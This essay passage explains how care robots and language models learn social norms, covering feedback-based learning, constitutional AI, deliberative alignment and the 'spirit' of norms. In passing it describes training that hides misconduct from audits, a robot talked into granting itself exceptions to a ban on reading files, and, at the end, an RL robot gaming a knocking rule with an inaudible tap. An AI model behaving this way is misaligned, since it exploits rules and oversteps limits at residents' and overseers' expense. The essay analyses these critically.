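Here f is the teacher's rating, which can be negative. Suppose the care robot values knocking at 8.1 and walking in at 9, so it knocks with a probability of 29%. If the nurse tells it to knock, it changes its reward estimate to make knocking more likely. If it walks in and she rates this −2, it changes the estimate to make walking in less likely. Both messages have the same effect when there are only two actions. With ten actions, the instruction still identifies the right one, but the bad rating leaves nine possibilities.

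Like Ho and colleagues' message-reading programs, the robot treats ratings as information and doesn't try to collect high ones.

Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 50 cells in five colours, where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid prohibited rooms. Its reward depended only on a cell's colour, so a lesson about one cell applied to every cell of that colour. This is a simple way to define where a norm applies, but it worked because the designers already knew that colour was what mattered.

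The teachers in this test were programs. Some evaluated the robot's current behaviour by its long-term consequences. Under these teachers, a far-sighted robot reached the goal but broke many norms, while a short-sighted one kept the norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Teachers that judged only the latest move, as though the robot would behave perfectly from then on, taught far-sighted robots to reach the goal and keep the norms.

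Mixing this second kind of evaluation with instruction also worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. Hsiung and colleagues judged 70% instruction and 30% evaluation the best compromise, although the exact proportions mattered little. The programs chose between instruction and evaluation at random. People choose more deliberately, which might make them better teachers, but they also make mistakes and disagree with one another.

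In a related paper from the group, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), simulated teachers told the robot which rooms it could use instead of guiding it through each room step by step. The robot then learned faster and performed better. Telling a care robot to stay out of the lounge should likewise be quicker than correcting each turn it makes near the lounge door.

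### Norms that models learn from text

A robot that uses a language model has learned many norms before anyone in the nursing home instructs it. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. To predict what follows "He walked in without knocking, and she", the model has to learn that people tend to object to this. The text includes many examples of people violating norms and others reacting, so the model can learn a familiar norm without breaking it.

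Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured how much models learn this way. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. By coincidence, 555 people in the United States also took part. Each of them rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked four models to predict the average ratings:

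| Model | Average error | People it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

(These figures round the models' predictions to whole numbers, because people could give only whole numbers. Without rounding, GPT-4.5 beat everyone.)

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own ratings. Someone who thinks dancing in a lift is fine might give it an 8 while knowing that most people would disagree. If the average were 3, this would count as an error of 5 points. Strimling and colleagues reply that a person who rates appropriateness is mainly reporting a shared norm, not a personal taste. That is reasonable, but it would be fairer to ask people to predict the average too. The models' small errors still show that text contains a great deal of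 information about everyday norms in America, the only country the study tested.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People gave mumbling at the cinema an average rating of 4.0, but all four models predicted less than 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models relied on mumbling's generally bad reputation and missed that it is the politest way to talk during a film. Three of the four also rated reading in church much too low, perhaps because they didn't take hymn books and prayers into account.

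Some RL methods use one language model to judge another. The judge may share the other model's misunderstandings and reward them.

### Training on a written specification

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it on the document. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model first answers a request, then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers then train it to produce the improved answers directly. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and RL then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

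OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. The developers put the relevant rules in the prompt and have the model reason about them before it answers. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the best of this reasoning, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they train the model with RL, using rewards from another model that can read the rules.

Suppose the rule forbids revealing a resident's diagnosis to visitors. Either method could let a care robot's language model practise with thousands of imaginary visitors, without revealing anything about a real resident. RL still improves how the model applies the rule, but the rule's content comes from the document. If a reward enforces the rule, the model may still, as Baum and colleagues worry, learn to weigh the penalty for disclosure against other rewards instead of treating disclosure as forbidden.

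Early specifications often consisted of short rules, but recent ones give more reasons. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic moved away from a simple list for Claude towards principles meant to teach it how to think. The new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that it "plays a crucial role in our training process".

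Results Anthropic published in 2026 suggest that teaching a model the reasons behind norms helps. Training could suppress harmful actions in one kind of test without improving the model's behaviour in separate audits, which is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. The best methods taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it richer descriptions of its intended character. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably reduced harmful actions by more than a factor of three in a test unrelated to the documents. When Anthropic then trained versions of a small model with RL, those that started out better aligned remained better aligned than the others.

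In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about a specification before training them on examples. Models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. A hypothetical pair of robots shows how this might work. Both learn to knock from the same recordings, but one has read that knocking protects residents' privacy, and the other that it prevents collisions with people behind the door. At a glass door with a resident dressing in plain view, the first robot has a reason to knock and the second doesn't. The explanation can therefore guide behavior in cases that the examples leave open.

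When researchers trained models with 120 billion parameters on constitutional material, the models behaved better by default, but the advantage didn't last in situations involving pressure or conflict, where norms matter most. This kind of material covers broad matters like honesty and harm, so a robot would still need to learn where a particular nursing home keeps its wheelchairs and who may move them.

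### Unwritten, changing and conflicting norms

Many local norms are unwritten and seldom stated aloud, but a robot can ask about them. Malle and colleagues found that people are good at recognising norms they might not think of unprompted. They showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked whether various norms applied. Participants recognised a scene's own prescriptions more than nine times out of ten, but they also accepted about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes. A robot that asked "Should I do this here?" might therefore collect many norms that nobody in the home would have thought to demand. It could reduce this problem by checking whether people also follow the norms they accept.

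Stated norms can also go out of date. A nurse can replace one sentence without retraining the robot, but she has to remember to tell it. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, address the technical part of this problem by letting an agent's plans take account of changing norms. The robot also needs a way to notice when a norm has changed. If it sees that nobody has followed a rule for weeks, it could at least ask whether the rule still applies.

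When two stated norms conflict, the robot needs some way to choose. Scheutz and Little describe earlier work in which each norm has a weight, and the agent minimises the total weight of the norms it breaks and breaks them for as short a time as possible. If waiting for an answer has a weight of 3 and helping someone who has fallen has a weight of 10, a robot that hears a fall should go in. But the weights add up, so if going in meant breaking four norms with a weight of 3 each, the total would be 12 and the robot would stay outside. A related method infers the weights from how people resolve such conflicts, so a designer need not set them. Both methods were practical only in small, simple environments.

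### The broken traffic light

Even a clear and current norm doesn't always determine what to do. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) give the example of a broken red light that never turns green. The rule is to stop and wait, but nobody thinks a driver must wait forever. Arnold and Scheutz use the "spirit" of a norm to mean the often unstated criteria for following it as circumstances change.

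The care robot would have the same problem with a resident who has lost her voice. The nurse told it to knock and wait for an answer. Because the resident can't answer, the robot would follow the instruction and never deliver her water.

A designer could add an exception for broken lights, but the robot would need to know how long a light must stay red to count as broken and what to do next. If it treated a broken light as a green one, it might drive straight into crossing traffic. A driver who knows that traffic lights exist to prevent collisions will look both ways and cross slowly. The driver can therefore work out from the rule's purpose when to stop following it literally and what to do instead. At the silent resident's door, the purpose is privacy, so the robot might call out, open the door a little and wait again, or fetch a nurse.

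Arnold and Scheutz doubt that rewards can teach the spirit of a norm, because people who follow only its letter tend to get rolled eyes instead of a clear reprimand. A shopper who takes twelve huge cases of bottles to a checkout for twelve items or fewer has obeyed the sign, and the people behind may only sigh. They also question RL from human feedback, in which people compare a model's possible actions and a reward model learns from their choices. They ask whether it would take 100 comparisons, 1,000 or more to teach the spirit of "wait for your turn". When every available action breaks some norm, people may not agree on which is better, or the right choice may depend on a justification that the comparison leaves out.

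This objection is now weaker for familiar cases. People have written so much about broken traffic lights that a language model can probably explain what to do at one without any comparisons. Models also improve when they are taught reasons, which fits Arnold and Scheutz's view that a robot needs to know why a norm applies. But the mumbling example shows that models can still miss how a situation changes the meaning of an action, and a rule specific to one nursing home may not be explained in any text.

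A robot that considers a norm's purpose is also easier to persuade to break it. Arnold and Scheutz note that people often justify breaking norms by claiming that nobody was harmed or that they had a more important reason. A visitor might tell the robot that the ban on reading residents' files is there to keep out strangers and doesn't apply to family. Unlike a robot that applies the ban literally, one that reasons about its purpose might agree, so it would need limits on which exceptions it can grant without asking the staff.

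### Dividing the work

Arnold and Scheutz propose to split norm learning into four parts, which an agent could learn side by side:

1. Learn which situations belong together as a context for norms, such as "someone is asking for directions".
2. Learn explicit norms for that context.
3. Learn which of those norms to follow when they can't all apply.
4. Learn which of the remaining actions best achieve the goal.

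RL belongs in the fourth part, after the norms have limited what the agent may do. Arnold and Scheutz think researchers know how to solve only this part. The first part is difficult because people ask for directions in hotel lobbies, in car parks and over the phone. These situations have no physical feature in common, but in each, one person wants to know something and another may be able to help. Language models have probably made the first part easier since 2023, because they can classify a situation from a description of what the people in it want.

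Scheutz and Little's supermarket agent already works in a similar way. It learns which actions are permitted from observation and uses RL to choose among them. Because its norms are explicit, the agent can also give a reason such as "I had to pay before leaving the store", and a person can correct the reason if it is wrong.

Malle and colleagues describe how a team might build such a robot for a real workplace. The team first collects a starting set of norms from surveys, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews. A program without a body then proposes actions for various situations, and people tell it which ones are inappropriate. Next, a simulated robot tries out its norms in virtual reality, where it can safely explore their boundaries. A physical robot starts work only when the simulated one is reliable. The robot still learns from its errors, but makes many of them before it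 meets a resident.

The nurses could tell the care robot the rule about knocking, and the robot could learn how long to wait by watching them. RL in a simulator could teach it to carry a full glass and open a door quietly. The residents' reactions would then help it learn whatever the nurses had forgotten to mention.

A robot trained with RL could still exploit gaps in the norms. Suppose the rule is to knock and wait five seconds, and the reward favours fast deliveries. The robot might learn to use the lightest, quickest tap its software counts as a knock. It would be following the rule exactly, but residents would hear nothing before the door opened. A penalty from an annoyed resident might teach it to avoid her room, or to wait longer after the same inaudible tap. Telling it "I never hear you knock" would identify the tap as the problem.
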